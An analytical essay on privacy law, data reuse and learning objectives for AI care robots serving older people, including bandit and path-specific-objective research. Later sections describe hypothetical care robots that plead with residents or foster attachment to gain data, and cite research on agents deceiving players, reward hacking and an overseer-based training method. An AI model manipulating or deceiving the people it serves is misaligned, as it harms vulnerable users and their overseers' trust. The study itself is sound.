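America's main health privacy law, HIPAA, applies to health insurers, most health care providers, and companies that handle patients' data for them. It will often protect a robot's recordings if a hospital supplies the robot as part of treatment, but usually not if a daughter orders the same robot online. The American caregivers in the survey by Londoño and colleagues consistently mentioned HIPAA when they discussed privacy, so some might wrongly assume that it protects a patient who buys a robot privately.

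Other laws fill part of this gap. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive customers or treat them unfairly, and makers of many health apps and devices must tell users if they disclose health data without permission. Washington State's law goes further. Since 2024, it has generally required companies to get consent to collect health data that a requested service doesn't require, and separate consent to share it. People can sue companies that break this law.

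The FTC has made companies delete models as well as data. In 2021, it required Everalbum, a photo app, to delete face recognition models built with users' photos. In a case closer to care, the FTC alleged in 2023 that Ring, Amazon's home camera company, had let staff and contractors watch customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms without proper consent. The FTC also alleged that one employee had viewed thousands of recordings of women from cameras in places such as bedrooms and bathrooms. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the models and algorithms it had derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

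European regulators can also order a company to erase a model it developed with unlawfully processed data, according to a December 2024 statement by the board that coordinates them. Such orders remove much of the reward for taking data improperly, but they come years after the recording and depend on an investigator finding out. They also do little about a company that accurately described its plans in a policy its users could not understand.

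### China's rules on companions

On 15 July 2026, China brought into force rules on AI services that imitate human personalities and provide continuing emotional interaction. They encourage using the technology to provide companionship for older people, but forbid providers from making it their goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence.

Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes providers' duties. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not keep the conversation going, which would outlaw most of Jessie's replies to a goodbye. Providers need a user's explicit consent to share conversations with third parties, unless another law allows it, and must let users copy and delete their conversations. They must also give older users guidance on healthy use and display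 prominent warnings about risks.

China's final rule bars providers from training models on sensitive personal information in users' conversations without separate consent, unless another law permits it. The draft required separate consent for training on any interaction data, according to CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*. Chinese law counts health information as sensitive, so if Julia had lived in China and used an AI companion, the final rule would have covered her complaints about a bad hip but probably not her story about the motorbike. Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026) reports that users get "full control over their personal data", which overstates what the final text gives them.

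China's government also dropped a proposed ban on services that imitate an older user's relatives. The ban could have affected a doll that calls its owner "Grandma". *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026) reports that consultation on the draft closed in January. The final rules ban virtual relatives only for children.

The rules also probably don't cover a fall detector or a simple reminder system, because neither provides emotional interaction. According to Latham & Watkins, they are also unlikely to apply to providers outside China. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), and it applies only in cases of harm to someone's life or health. A large company could easily pay this, but the authorities can also order it to stop the service.

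### After the owner dies

When someone dies, their companion robot may hold years of their conversations. *Robot study gives seniors say in era of AI* (Sweatman, 2026) reports on a Canadian study in which Clara Xie, a doctoral student at the University of Calgary, is asking older people what should happen to those conversations. Xie is apparently the Clara Xi who worked on the privacy rules. "We don't know the answers," she told the newspaper in October 2026, when the study was still under way.

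Older people have started to think about the question for other kinds of data. In *That's something that as a senior person you have to consider now*, researchers interviewed 16 older adults about what should happen to their messages, photos and social media accounts, and concluded that people need to know more about planning for this. A robot's records are harder to plan for because the owner may not know what they contain. Julia's husband might treasure a recording of the motorbike story, but a daughter who inherited her mother's conversations could find months of complaints about herself.

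Laws on dead people's data vary a good deal. As *The Making of Digital Ghosts* (2025) notes, the GDPR excludes such data, though EU countries can make their own rules, and Denmark extends protection for ten years after death. HIPAA protects a patient's records for 50 years after death, but only if it already covered them. In China, close relatives can generally ask to see, copy or delete the data for their own legitimate reasons, unless the person who died arranged otherwise.

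*Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025) proposes that chatbot companies delete a dead user's data in a way that others can verify, remove its influence from their models, let chosen heirs control it, and use it only for purposes the user agreed to. Companies first have to find out that a user has died, and the paper reports that Replika, a companion app, has no reliable way to do so. The operator of a care assistant should find out more easily, because someone will usually come to collect the assistant. Until the Canadian results are available, a cautious operator could stop all new secondary use when a user dies and give relatives only the recordings the user had chosen for them.

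### Keeping data at home, and deleting it

Technical limits work even if nobody reads the policy. The simplest is to keep the recordings and the learning on the device. Other patients then don't benefit from the learning, and a relative or visiting technician can still open the device.

Federated learning tries to improve a shared model without collecting everyone's recordings. In the version that McMahan and colleagues at Google described in 2017, training goes round in a loop:

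1. The operator sends the current model to a group of devices.
2. Each device trains its copy on the data in that home.
3. The devices send back their updated models, without the recordings.
4. The operator averages the updates, giving more weight to devices with more data, and starts again.

Suppose a model learns from 900 minutes of one man's speech and 100 minutes of one woman's, with each person's data weighted by its length. His data alone would raise one of the model's parameters by 1, and hers would lower it by 1. The weighted average change is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8, which is close to the change his data alone would have produced. A person who rarely speaks therefore has little influence, even though the software may understand her worst. An operator can change the weights, but only after noticing the problem.

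The updates can also reveal private data. In *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), Ligeng Zhu, Zhijian Liu and Song Han reconstructed images and text from such updates. Operators can combine many homes' updates before anyone sees them, or add random noise. But Bagdasaryan, Poursaeed and Shmatikov (2019) found that training with such noise reduces accuracy most for groups with few examples in the training data. People with dementia could easily be one of these groups.

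Federated learning does not remove the operator's stake either. An answer can improve the shared model even if it never leaves the bedroom, so the assistant in the waking example would still have a reason to ask too often.

Removing what a shared model has learned from someone is harder than deleting their files. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) describes a method that divides the training data into separate groups and trains a model on each. With 20 equal groups, deleting one person's recordings means retraining one model on at most a twentieth of the data. The operator has to plan for this before training, and the combined models may be less accurate than a single model trained on all the data.

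Deletion can also improve care. *Responsible Personalisation* (2026) warns that old data can entrench outdated assumptions about a user who has changed, and recommends that systems forget selectively while they are still in use. For example, a woman who used to love spicy food but now finds it hurts her mouth would benefit if her assistant forgot the old preference.

### Changing the operator's terms

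People often accept training on their data because it comes bundled with help, and China's requirement of separate consent addresses this. It works best if the service continues unchanged after a refusal. Hyodol, for instance, could ask for consent to train its chatbot separately from consent to share recordings with welfare workers. But people still have to understand the question, and a company can ask it every week until they are tired enough to agree.

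Public buyers can set conditions on secondary use without relying on each resident. Xi and Oehlberg note that American government agencies have already supplied companion robots such as ElliQ on a large scale. Suppose a city wants 600 robots and receives two offers, €50 a month per robot without secondary use and €42 with it. The second offer saves the city 8 × 600 × 12 = €57,600 a year in exchange for residents' data. If the city bans secondary use in the tender, every bidder has to price the service without it. The city could instead allow uses that help people with similar needs and require the company to publish what it learns, but someone would then have to inspect the company's training data, which few city governments know how to do. These conditions don't protect households that buy their own robots.

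A company could partly answer the charge of exploitation by paying users for recordings, lowering their fees, or giving them free access to the improved version. But for someone living on a small pension, a discount can be another reason she can't afford to refuse. If a relative or care home pays the bill, the discount may not reach her. Paying her also doesn't make up for her never having understood what she was selling.

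A legal duty of loyalty would go further than any of these. Lawyers and trustees already owe this duty to the people who depend on them. In the 2010s, the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies that hold sensitive data as "information fiduciaries", and Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog later argued that such companies should have to act in the best interests of the people who trust them with it. The idea fits care assistants well, because the operator knows far more than the user, who can't easily check what the operator does.

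Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that company directors already owe loyalty to shareholders, whose interests may conflict with those of users. This seems a strong objection to relying on a vague promise of loyalty from a company that earns its money from advertising. It is weaker against a narrow duty for operators of care assistants, who can charge fees instead. Lawmakers would still need to decide whether the operator owes loyalty to the mother who uses the robot or the daughter who pays for it, and to allow for people like Martha, who wanted her recordings to help others. They would also have to let a court or regulator see how the operator scores its assistant, because a bonus of 3 points for each answer would clearly breach the duty, but nobody in the room with the assistant could detect it.

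## Objectives that limit experiments on the person served

Even if an operator accepted a duty of loyalty and took the 3-point bonus out of its assistant's score, the assistant could still have a reason to experiment on people. When a resident becomes frightened in the evening, the assistant might play music, ask about her family or dim the lights. It can find out how well each of these works only by trying it, and a new approach may be worse than the usual one. If the assistant served a whole nursing home and counted everyone's welfare equally, it would sometimes try something on one resident mainly because the result would help the others. Computer scientists have proposed several objectives that limit such experiments, but most protect the individual less than they seem to.

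### The bandit problem

Mathematicians call this a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or "one-armed bandits", and doesn't know which pays best. In each round, a system picks one option and sees only that option's reward. *Exploration and Persuasion* (Slivkins, 2021) traces the problem to the design of medical trials that would produce useful data while harming patients as little as possible.

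A system that always picks what looks best can keep missing a better option. Suppose a resident's favourite songs are worth 6 points to her on a bad evening. A new way of talking to her is equally likely to be worth 8 or 2, and one try would show which. Because the new way is worth 5 on average, the system keeps playing songs, even though there is a 50% chance that the new way is better. Slivkins describes the same problem with two options of fixed but unknown value.

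In practice, one try seldom shows which approach works better. If one approach calms people 60% of the time and another 50%, an experimenter needs about 385 tries of each to have a good chance of telling them apart. With a single resident and one try an evening, that would take more than two years, and halving the difference would roughly quadruple that time. An operator therefore has a strong reason to pool results from many residents.

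### Who pays for the first try

Suppose a home has 100 residents who each have one bad evening, and the new way of talking would be worth the same to all of them. The first resident gets 5 on average instead of 6. Everyone after her gets 8 if the new way of talking worked and 6 from songs if it didn't, or 7 on average. The total is 5 + 99 × 7 = 698, compared with 600 if the assistant had stuck to songs.

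If the first attempt is also clumsy and frightens her, she loses another 50 points, but the total is still 648. An assistant that maximised the total would go ahead. She would lose 51 points on average so that 99 other people could gain one each.

Standard methods for bandit problems work this way. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Ray Chowdhury, 2026) explains that they spread early losses over everyone who comes later. A method can achieve the best possible long-run average even if a sizeable share of its first patients could expect no benefit.

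If one resident has all 100 of those evenings, the totals are the same, but the person who bears the burden of the experiment also gets the later benefit. Trying the new approach is in her own interest if she has more than 52 evenings left with the fright included, or more than two without it. An objective that only adds up welfare gives both cases the same value, although her case is personalisation and the case with 100 residents burdens the first resident for other people's benefit.

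A system's experiments can also leave some of its daily users worse off than others. *Envious Explore and Exploit* (Ben-Porat, Ganfi and Markovetzki, 2025) describes a system that chooses between two options whose values change only from one day to the next, like a restaurant's special. Each is worth between 0 and 1. The first person of the day gets the first option and can expect 1/2. If it turns out to be worth at least 1/2, the second person gets it too. Otherwise she gets the other option, so overall she can expect 5/8.

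In a care home, a resident who always got up first would fall about 46 points behind a late riser over a year. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that a system that can influence who comes first can keep the gap below a limit that doesn't grow over time. An operator could do this without changing total welfare by varying which room the assistant visits first.

### Three guarantees

Bahar, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2020), in *Fiduciary Bandits*, argue that a system should promise something to each person individually, whatever it does for everyone else. The strictest promise, based on the fiduciary duty in law, is that the system will use everything it knows to choose the best option for the person it is serving. The system that gets stuck on songs follows this rule, and it rarely learns much.

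They therefore propose two weaker guarantees, both of which compare the system with a default, the option a person would have chosen without it. The ex-ante guarantee lets the system choose by lottery if the lottery's expected value is at least that of the default. The ex-post guarantee requires every option the lottery might pick to meet this standard by itself. In both cases, the system must calculate the values from all it has learned so far.

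In their example, the first option is equally likely to be worth any whole number from 0 to 30, the second from 0 to 20, and the third from 0 to 10. The expected values are therefore 15, 10 and 5, and the first option is the default. The system gives the first person this option, which turns out to be worth only 8.

The second option now looks better than the default and the third looks worse. If the system gives the next person the second option with probability *p* and the third otherwise, the ex-ante guarantee requires 10*p* + 5(1 − *p*) to be at least 8. So *p* must be at least 0.6, and the system may try the third option up to 40% of the time. The ex-post guarantee rules out the third option, because 5 is less than 8, but allows the second. The table shows what the system may give the next person for three possible values of the first option.

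| Value of the first option | Strict duty | Ex-post guarantee | Ex-ante guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | First option | First option | First option |
| 8 | Second option | First or second | Any, but the third at most 40% of the time |
| 4 | Second option | Any | Any |

The lottery is useful because the order of the tries matters. If the system starts with the second option, there is a 43% chance that it will be worth 8 or less. The system would then have nothing left to balance the third option and could never try it. If the lottery picks the third option first, the system can still try the second afterwards.

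All three promises can prevent useful discoveries. When the first option is worth 12, none of them lets the system try the second, which has a 38% chance of being better. Bahar and colleagues calculate that with 30 options worth between 0 and 30, an unrestricted system can, in the worst cases, produce about 19 times as much welfare as one that keeps the ex-ante guarantee. They also find that when the options look much alike in advance, this guarantee reduces total welfare by at most an eighth. The ex-post guarantee can reduce it by much more.

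### The guarantees in a care home

The ex-ante guarantee applies to the lottery as a whole, so it does not protect a resident who draws the bad option. A resident who gets the third option can expect 5, although the system already had an option that would have given her 8 for certain. She lives through that evening only once, so having had a 60% chance of something better is little comfort.

The guarantee even permits options that do harm on average. *Efficient Individually Rational Recommender System under Stochastic Order* (2025), by the same four researchers, gives an example with a default worth 0, one option worth 2 on average and another worth −1. The system may choose the harmful option two-thirds of the time, since ⅓ × 2 − ⅔ × 1 = 0. Bahar and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds only before the option is drawn. Their new method plans the order of tries much faster than the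 old one, which makes it more practical for a system with many options, but it offers people the same protection.

Comparing the system with a default also gives the least protection to people with the worst alternatives. When the first option was worth 8, the system could try the third option 40% of the time, but when the first was worth 4, there was no limit. If nobody else would come when a woman is frightened at night, her default may be worth close to zero, and the guarantee would allow almost any experiment on her.

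The standard also doesn't rise when the system finds something better. If the second option turns out to be worth 9, the system may still give the next person the third option a quarter of the time, because 0.75 × 9 + 0.25 × 5 = 8, which still meets the standard. A person given the third option loses 4 points on average, in exchange for a 1 in 11 chance of finding that it is worth 10, which would let later people gain 1 point.

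The model also assumes that trying an option once reveals its value permanently and for everyone. But a song may soothe a woman on Monday and upset her on Thursday, and it may mean nothing to her neighbour. When results vary this much, a system has to produce bad results many times to learn from them. The 2020 paper leaves changing rewards to future work, and the 2025 paper still assumes that rewards are fixed.

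Bahar and colleagues say that relaxing the strict duty may be impossible in health care. This seems right for an assistant that manages someone's medicine or distress. It is less obvious for one that picks background music, where a bad choice leads to a few dull minutes.

People may also refuse to take part in an experiment if they know about it. Slivkins explains that a system can persuade self-interested people to explore only if it withholds some of its information. The version of *Fiduciary Bandits* for people who can refuse does this by picking one person at random from each large batch to explore, without revealing who was picked, even to that person. In *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* (Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues, 2021), a planner uses the same idea to recommend medical treatments. A person follows the advice because it is probably based on good results, although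 it may be part of the experiment.

The people in these models know the system's rules, so nobody deceives them about the plan. Someone who understood the odds could reasonably accept them, as volunteers do in a trial where they don't know which drug they are taking. A resident with dementia may be unable to understand the odds and might follow the advice only because she trusts the voice that reminds her to eat.

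### Averages that count the worst-off more

Another approach is for the system to maximise the geometric mean of patients' welfare instead of the ordinary average. If two patients get 9 and 1, their average is 5, the same as if they got 5 each. The geometric mean of two values is the square root of their product, so it is 3 in the first case and 5 in the second. Economists call this kind of measure Nash social welfare. A system that maximises it has less reason to sacrifice its first patients.

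Sarkar and colleagues study even stricter measures and prove that, under them, no method can avoid a larger shortfall compared with always choosing the best option. Going from 4 options to 16 roughly doubles the shortfall under an ordinary average, but roughly quadruples it under one of the stricter measures. Their method first looks for an option with strong evidence of some benefit, which they call an anchor. It then pairs each risky try with a safe use of the anchor, so that no patient's expected result falls too low.

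That protection, like the ex-ante guarantee, applies before the draw. If a coin decides which of two patients gets 9 and which gets 1, each can expect 5, so the pair scores 5. In *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits*, Ghosh (2026) objects that a trial happens only once, so nobody experiences the average of many repetitions. Ghosh calculates the score from what the system actually chose in each complete run, which gives this pair a 3. A system can learn about as fast under this stricter measure.

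This is an improvement, but the measure still uses each option's average value, so a man's bad reaction to something that usually works doesn't lower the score. The method also fails if any option is worth nothing on average, because trying it once makes the whole product zero. Sarkar and colleagues assume that no option does harm on average, which they think is reasonable when researchers have screened the options for safety. For a care assistant, somebody would have to do that screening before the first evening, and an approach that is safe for most residents could still terrify one who associates it with something in her past.

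### Sharing the cost between groups

When a system can learn the same thing from several groups of people, it sometimes runs most of its experiments on one group. Baek and Farias (2021), in *Fair Exploration via Axiomatic Bargaining*, give a simple case with three options. Group A can use the first and second, and group B the first and third. The first option is worst for both groups, but the system has to try it to find that out. Each try loses someone in group A 0.5 points or someone in group B 0.7, so the system loses the fewest points by experimenting only on group A, and group B benefits from the results without losing any.

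One proposal is to divide the loss from experimentation among groups as if they had bargained over it. The system works out what each group would lose by learning alone. A group's gain is how much less it loses by learning with the others, and the system looks for the plan that maximizes the product of the gains. In a simulation with two groups, this raised the total loss by 4.7% after 3,000 rounds.

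Baek and Farias also applied the method to records of 5,700 patients who had taken warfarin, a blood thinner. The right dose can be ten times higher for one patient than for another, and a wrong one can be dangerous. The table shows their results for three racial groups, which the paper calls A, B and C. The figures measure losses from wrong doses given while learning, and are useful only for comparison.

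| Group | Loss if it learned alone | Gain under the cheapest plan | Gain under bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25.6 | 23.7 | 25.6 |
| B | 74.8 | 69.2 | 49.4 |
| C | 78.6 | 7.6 | 24.6 |
| All | 179.1 | 100.4 | 99.6 |

Under the plan with the largest total gain, group C gained almost nothing from sharing what the system learned. Bargaining more than tripled group C's gain and reduced the total by only 0.8%. Most of group C's increase came from group B, which had been gaining the most. With patients grouped by age instead, those aged 70 and over already gained far more than younger patients, so bargaining reduced their gain from 54.9 to 48.7. Maximizing the total gain therefore doesn't always place the burden of learning on older people. These figures were calculated from a model fitted to the records, so they don't show how any patient fared.

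*Collaborative Min-Max Regret in Grouped Multi-Armed Bandits* (2025) addresses the same problem differently, by minimizing the largest loss that any group bears.

In care, the results would depend heavily on how the assistant measured losses. If it counted visible distress, experiments would seem least harmful on people who show little of it, including some whose dementia has left them unable to complain. Bargaining would not correct this, because it relies on the same measurements. It also protects groups rather than individuals, so even if people with severe dementia bore only a fair share of the losses as a group, most of that share could fall on one woman.

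### A budget for each person

Xu, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, limit how much worse the system's choices for each patient can be expected to be than a cautious plan. The system compares every choice with the best cautious plan it can make from all the data so far, and adds up the expected shortfalls. The total must stay within a fixed limit, and better choices later in the treatment don't reduce it.

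With a budget of 10, for example, the system may experiment on a resident until her total loss passes 5, half the budget. If the first try leaves her 3 worse off, the system may try something else. If that leaves her another 4 worse off, her total loss is 7 and the experiments on her stop. This works only if no single try can cause a loss of more than half the budget. When another resident reaches the situation where the first resident's experiments ended, the system continues experimenting from there.

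This protects people better than the ex-ante guarantee because it limits what the system may do to one person after the draw as well as before it, and because the standard rises as the system learns. Once the assistant knows that a quiet conversation works better than songs, it has to compare new experiments with the conversation.

In a simulation of treatment for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, the method stayed within the budget most of the time and learned about as fast as competing methods, which exceeded the budget far more often. In a simulation of HIV treatment, the method's best results were about as good as those of a system with no budget.

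However, Xu and colleagues have to assume that a patient in any condition can reach any other condition fairly quickly, whatever the system does. A resident who breaks her hip may never fully recover. The budget also limits only expected losses, so an unlucky resident could still lose more than it allows. Somebody has to set the budget, and a company that wanted data might set it high. A resident would have no way of knowing whether hers was 10 or 100.

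### Experiments that a strict duty would allow

Doctors already work under something close to the strict duty. Weisenthal (2025) points out in *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* that a doctor may not prescribe a cholesterol drug just to see whether it works, except in a trial. Doctors choose what seems best for each patient, observe the result and use what they learn to treat the next one. Weisenthal considers the ethics of experimentation one of the main obstacles to training chatbots to make treatment decisions.

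An assistant could learn in the same way, and it might learn more than the bandit examples suggest. If songs suit one resident and a walk suits another, doing what is best for each produces evidence about both activities. Slivkins notes that always choosing the best-known option can work well when people differ enough, though only under strong assumptions. But this evidence is harder to interpret than evidence from a trial. If the assistant takes only the fitter residents for walks, and they are calmer anyway, it may overestimate how much the walks help.

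The strict duty also allows some real experiments. When two approaches look equally good for a resident, the assistant can choose between them at random without expecting to make her worse off. Medical researchers call this uncertainty equipoise and use it to justify randomised trials. The duty would let an assistant compare two pieces of music it had no reason to choose between, but not test an approach it expected to fail.

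The duty needs one change to suit care. In *Fiduciary Bandits*, each person arrives once and never returns, so trying an option that looks worse can't benefit her later. A care assistant may see the same woman every evening. If it had to choose what looked best each time, it would play songs for years and never discover that she would have preferred conversation. A more sensible duty would count all the evenings she has left, so the assistant could experiment when she herself was likely to gain. Other residents could still benefit from what it learned, but that would not be a reason to experiment on her. If only other people would gain from an experiment, an operator would need volunteers like Martha and a proper trial.

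This depends heavily on how long the assistant expects her to live and her tastes to last. With the clumsy first attempt that lost her 50 points, she needed more than 52 remaining evenings to benefit overall. If the assistant expected 100 and she had only 30, she would lose 22 points on average from an experiment meant entirely for her good.

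## Objectives that remove the incentive to shape the person

An assistant can also raise its score by changing the person it serves. A resident who has grown attached to her robot may talk to it more, follow its suggestions and turn down visitors, and all of this could look like success in the robot's records. Limits on experiments do little to prevent this, because a system that has already learned that pleading works can keep pleading without experimenting. Some computer scientists have therefore designed objectives that give an assistant no credit for what it achieves by changing the person.

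### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Suppose a care robot can either encourage a resident to go on an outing or plead with her to stay. The operator rewards it for how much it helps her and for the data it later collects from her. Pleading makes her more attached to the robot, which leads her to talk to it more.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) analyses situations like this with causal influence diagrams, which show a decision, a reward and other parts of the world, with arrows from causes to effects. An instrumental control incentive is an incentive to influence something because doing so raises the objective. Everitt and colleagues proved that such an incentive is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision, through the thing influenced, to the reward. Here, such a path runs from the robot's choice to the resident's attachment, then to later data,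 and then to the reward.

| Part of the resident's day | Can the robot's choice affect it? | Does it affect the reward? | Is a control incentive possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her attachment to the robot | Yes | Yes, through later data | Yes |
| The weather | No | Yes, because a wet outing helps her less | No |
| Mud on her shoes | Yes | No | No |

Under an earlier definition, a system could have an incentive to influence the weather. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) points out that, under the same definition, a chess program always has an incentive to make its opponent resign at once, even if no move could bring that about.

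In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the exact definition of an incentive to control something by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One copy affects the world only through the thing in question, and the other has all the remaining effects. Suppose encouraging the outing gives the resident help worth 5 and later brings in data worth 2, while pleading gives her help worth 3 and later brings in data worth 6. Pleading scores 9 and the outing 7, so the robot pleads. If only the copy that works through attachment is switched to encouraging the outing, the resident still gets help worth 3, but her attachment is what it would have been after the outing, so the later data are worth 2. The score drops from 9 to 5, so the robot has an incentive to control her attachment.

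The diagram shows only whether an incentive exists. If the operator gives data a weight of *w*, the outing scores 5 + 2*w* and pleading scores 3 + 6*w*, so the robot pleads only when *w* is above 0.5. At a weight of 0.1 it encourages the outing, although the incentive is still there and the diagram looks the same. A designer also has to know what affects what before drawing the arrows.

### Why the designer can't just fix the reward

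One remedy would be to reward the robot for producing the right amount of attachment, but nobody knows how much that is. Bang Chun-ja, who lives alone, found comfort in a doll that she preferred to people, and it is hard to say how fond of it she ought to be.

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) use the term "delicate state" for something like this, a part of the world that is hard to specify a reward for and vulnerable to deliberate manipulation. One of their examples is a person's political beliefs. There may be no defensible ranking of the beliefs she could hold, and even if there were, we might not trust an engineer to write it down.

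Leaving data out of the reward wouldn't necessarily solve the problem either. An attached resident may accept more of the robot's help tomorrow, so the 2 and the 6 in the example could stand for tomorrow's help instead. The robot would then plead even if its operator had no interest in her data. Farquhar and colleagues make the general point that a reward can omit the delicate state and still create an incentive to control it, because that state affects other things the reward includes.

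### Holding her attachment at its default

Their solution is a path-specific objective, which scores an action only for the effects that don't pass through the delicate state. In the example it works like this:

1. The designer chooses a default action, such as mentioning the outing once and leaving the decision to her.
2. The system predicts how attached she would be after the default action.
3. For each action the robot could take, the system predicts everything else that would follow, but holds her attachment at the predicted default level.
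4. The robot takes the action with the highest total reward under these predictions.

Suppose that with her attachment at its default level, later data would be worth 4.

| Action | Help | Later data, with her actual attachment | Ordinary score | Later data, with default attachment | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encourage the outing | 5 | 2 | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Plead with her to stay | 3 | 6 | 9 | 4 | 7 |

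Pleading scores 9 and the outing scores 7 under the ordinary objective, and the path-specific objective reverses these scores. Under the path-specific objective, raising the weight on data no longer changes the choice, because later data add the same amount to both actions' scores.

In reality, the outing still makes her less attached and brings in data worth only 2. The operator therefore gets a total of 7 instead of 9, and has to accept this loss to use the method. Farquhar and colleagues say the low reward is not a mistake, because the reward function doesn't include everything the designer cares about.

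### Two simulations

The first test is a small game in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing in the way, and the agent can push the person into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. When the person's position is treated as delicate and held at "on the path", the short path appears blocked even after a push, so the agent takes the long one and collects 1.

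The second test simulates a service that recommends articles. It has ten types of user and ten types of article, and the system receives a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more loyal and return more often, and users become more interested in whatever the system shows them. Periodically, copies of the best-performing recommenders replace the worst. This selection normally favours recommenders that make people's tastes more predictable. Farquhar and colleagues treated tastes as delicate, but loyalty as something a good service could fairly earn.

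Across 100 runs, simulated users' tastes drifted less with the path-specific objective than without it. The recommendations were about as accurate, loyalty changed at about the same rate, and training took less than 15% longer. Tastes still drifted somewhat, as they did even when the system chose articles at random, because the simulated users always came to like what they saw.

Deciding what counts as delicate would be harder in a care home. Loyalty to a news service is harmless enough, but loyalty to a care robot is close to the attachment the method is supposed to protect. A designer who copied the experiment's categories would let the robot build up that loyalty.

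### Side effects and dementia

Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate state is also stable, which Farquhar and colleagues define as unlikely to be harmed by unintended influence. They compare it to a puzzle box that comes apart if you press the right spots but survives being used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically and hear from many sides.

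A resident with dementia may find it harder to judge what she is told, and if she sees the robot all day and her family once a month, she hears few other views. Ito's fondness for Paro, the robotic seal, suggests that a machine can substantially affect someone's attachments even if no objective rewards it for doing so.

Suppose one way of chatting gives a resident help worth 6 and leaves her very attached to the robot, while another gives help worth 5 and leaves her closer to her neighbours. A robot with a path-specific objective picks the first, because the objective doesn't count attachment. Ward, Everitt and colleagues write in *Reward hacking from a causal perspective* that the method also doesn't prevent feedback loops. A resident who chats mostly with her robot may get fewer visits, which leaves her more time to chat with it.

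Other researchers have started to describe this problem more precisely. A 2025 revision of the paper by Carey and colleagues adds "impact incentives", which cover whatever an agent will affect, intentionally or not. Farquhar and colleagues note that one example is enough to show that a system is unstable, but proving that it is stable seems hard. It would be safer to assume that the attachments of people with dementia are unstable until there is good evidence otherwise.

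### Choosing the default

In the outing example, the default hardly matters. Both actions get the same amount for the later data, so the outing wins by 2 whatever that amount is. The default matters when the delicate state affects how well an action works. Suppose that on a bad evening the robot can sing with a resident or ring her sister. Ringing is worth 5, and singing is worth 8 if the resident is strongly attached to the robot and 2 if she isn't.

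Farquhar and colleagues describe three ways to set the default. The most principled is to simulate what would have happened under a policy the designer trusts. If a robot that never pleaded would have left her only weakly attached, singing scores 2 and the robot rings her sister. A designer who can't simulate this can estimate how people's attachments tend to develop naturally, or hold hers at its current level. With this last method, if she is already strongly attached, singing scores 8 and the robot sings.

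Using her present state is the easiest option, but it treats everything the robot has already done to her as part of the starting point. If good conversation makes her slightly more attached each week, the default also rises slightly each week. *Agent Incentives* contains a similar proposal, in which a recommender earns reward for the clicks that a separate model of the user's preferences predicts. Everitt and colleagues warn that the model has to predict what the original user would have clicked on, without including the effects of earlier posts. For a care home, this might mean recording what a resident liked when she moved in. But an old record would miss any changes the robot didn't cause, such as those from a new friendship or the progress of her illness.

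### An effect that experiments can't isolate

The designer also has to find out how attached the person would have been and what would have followed from that attachment. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that experiments can't identify the quantities their method needs, except for effects within a single step.

An outing may put a woman in a better mood, which makes the robot's help more useful to her the next day. The score should count this effect. Her better mood may also make her less attached to the robot and so reduce the data it later collects about her, which the score should ignore. To separate these effects, a researcher would need to observe her the next day with the mood she would have after going out and the attachment she would have if she had stayed in. A trial that offered outings to half the residents would show only the combined effect.

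A designer can calculate the separate effects in a simulation, or estimate them by making stronger assumptions. But to simulate residents realistically, an operator would need a lot of information about how people become attached to robots, much of it from recordings of people like those residents. Safeguarding a woman's attachment could therefore give the operator another reason to measure it.

### Influence that does her good

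Good care often works by changing what someone wants or believes. A woman who has been afraid to walk since a fall may need a carer who rebuilds her confidence over several weeks. If the designer treated her confidence as delicate, a care robot would get no credit for improving it and might just fetch things for her.

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, show how much can be lost by removing this incentive. In one of their games, an agent reports a number to a player who has to guess it. The agent usually earns more when the player guesses correctly, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the player. Training with a path-specific objective removed the agent's influence on the guess. The agent stopped deceiving the player, but it also learned nothing, because influencing the guess was its only way to earn a reward. The method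 rules out teaching and persuasion along with deception.

They had more success with a "shield", which checks new policies for deception and rejects any that fail. The agent then learned to report the number honestly. The check had to cover every possible situation, which was feasible in two tiny games but might not be in a person's home. It also needed a precise definition of deception, and there is no comparable definition of how much encouragement is too much for a frightened woman.

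Another approach is to penalise an assistant for changing the person. Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out that this also gives the assistant an incentive to prevent changes. A penalised robot might discourage a resident from making a friend, because the friendship would move her attachment away from the baseline. They say penalties make a system "try not to influence" her, whereas a system with a path-specific objective does not try to influence her at all. The path-specific objective seems better for someone who is still developing new interests.

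### Cutting the path elsewhere

An assistant rewarded only for what happens today has no reason to cultivate a person's attachment for tomorrow. *MONA* (2025), a paper on training AI systems, builds on this idea by combining the immediate reward for each action with an overseer's judgment of where the action is likely to lead. The paper proves that this removes the agent's incentive to control later states and rewards. A care robot trained this way would be rewarded for today's help and for a nurse's rating of its plan. It would still have an incentive to make its plan look good to the nurse. If the resident rated the plan herself, her attachment to the robot could influence her rating, and the robot would again have an incentive to cultivate that attachment.

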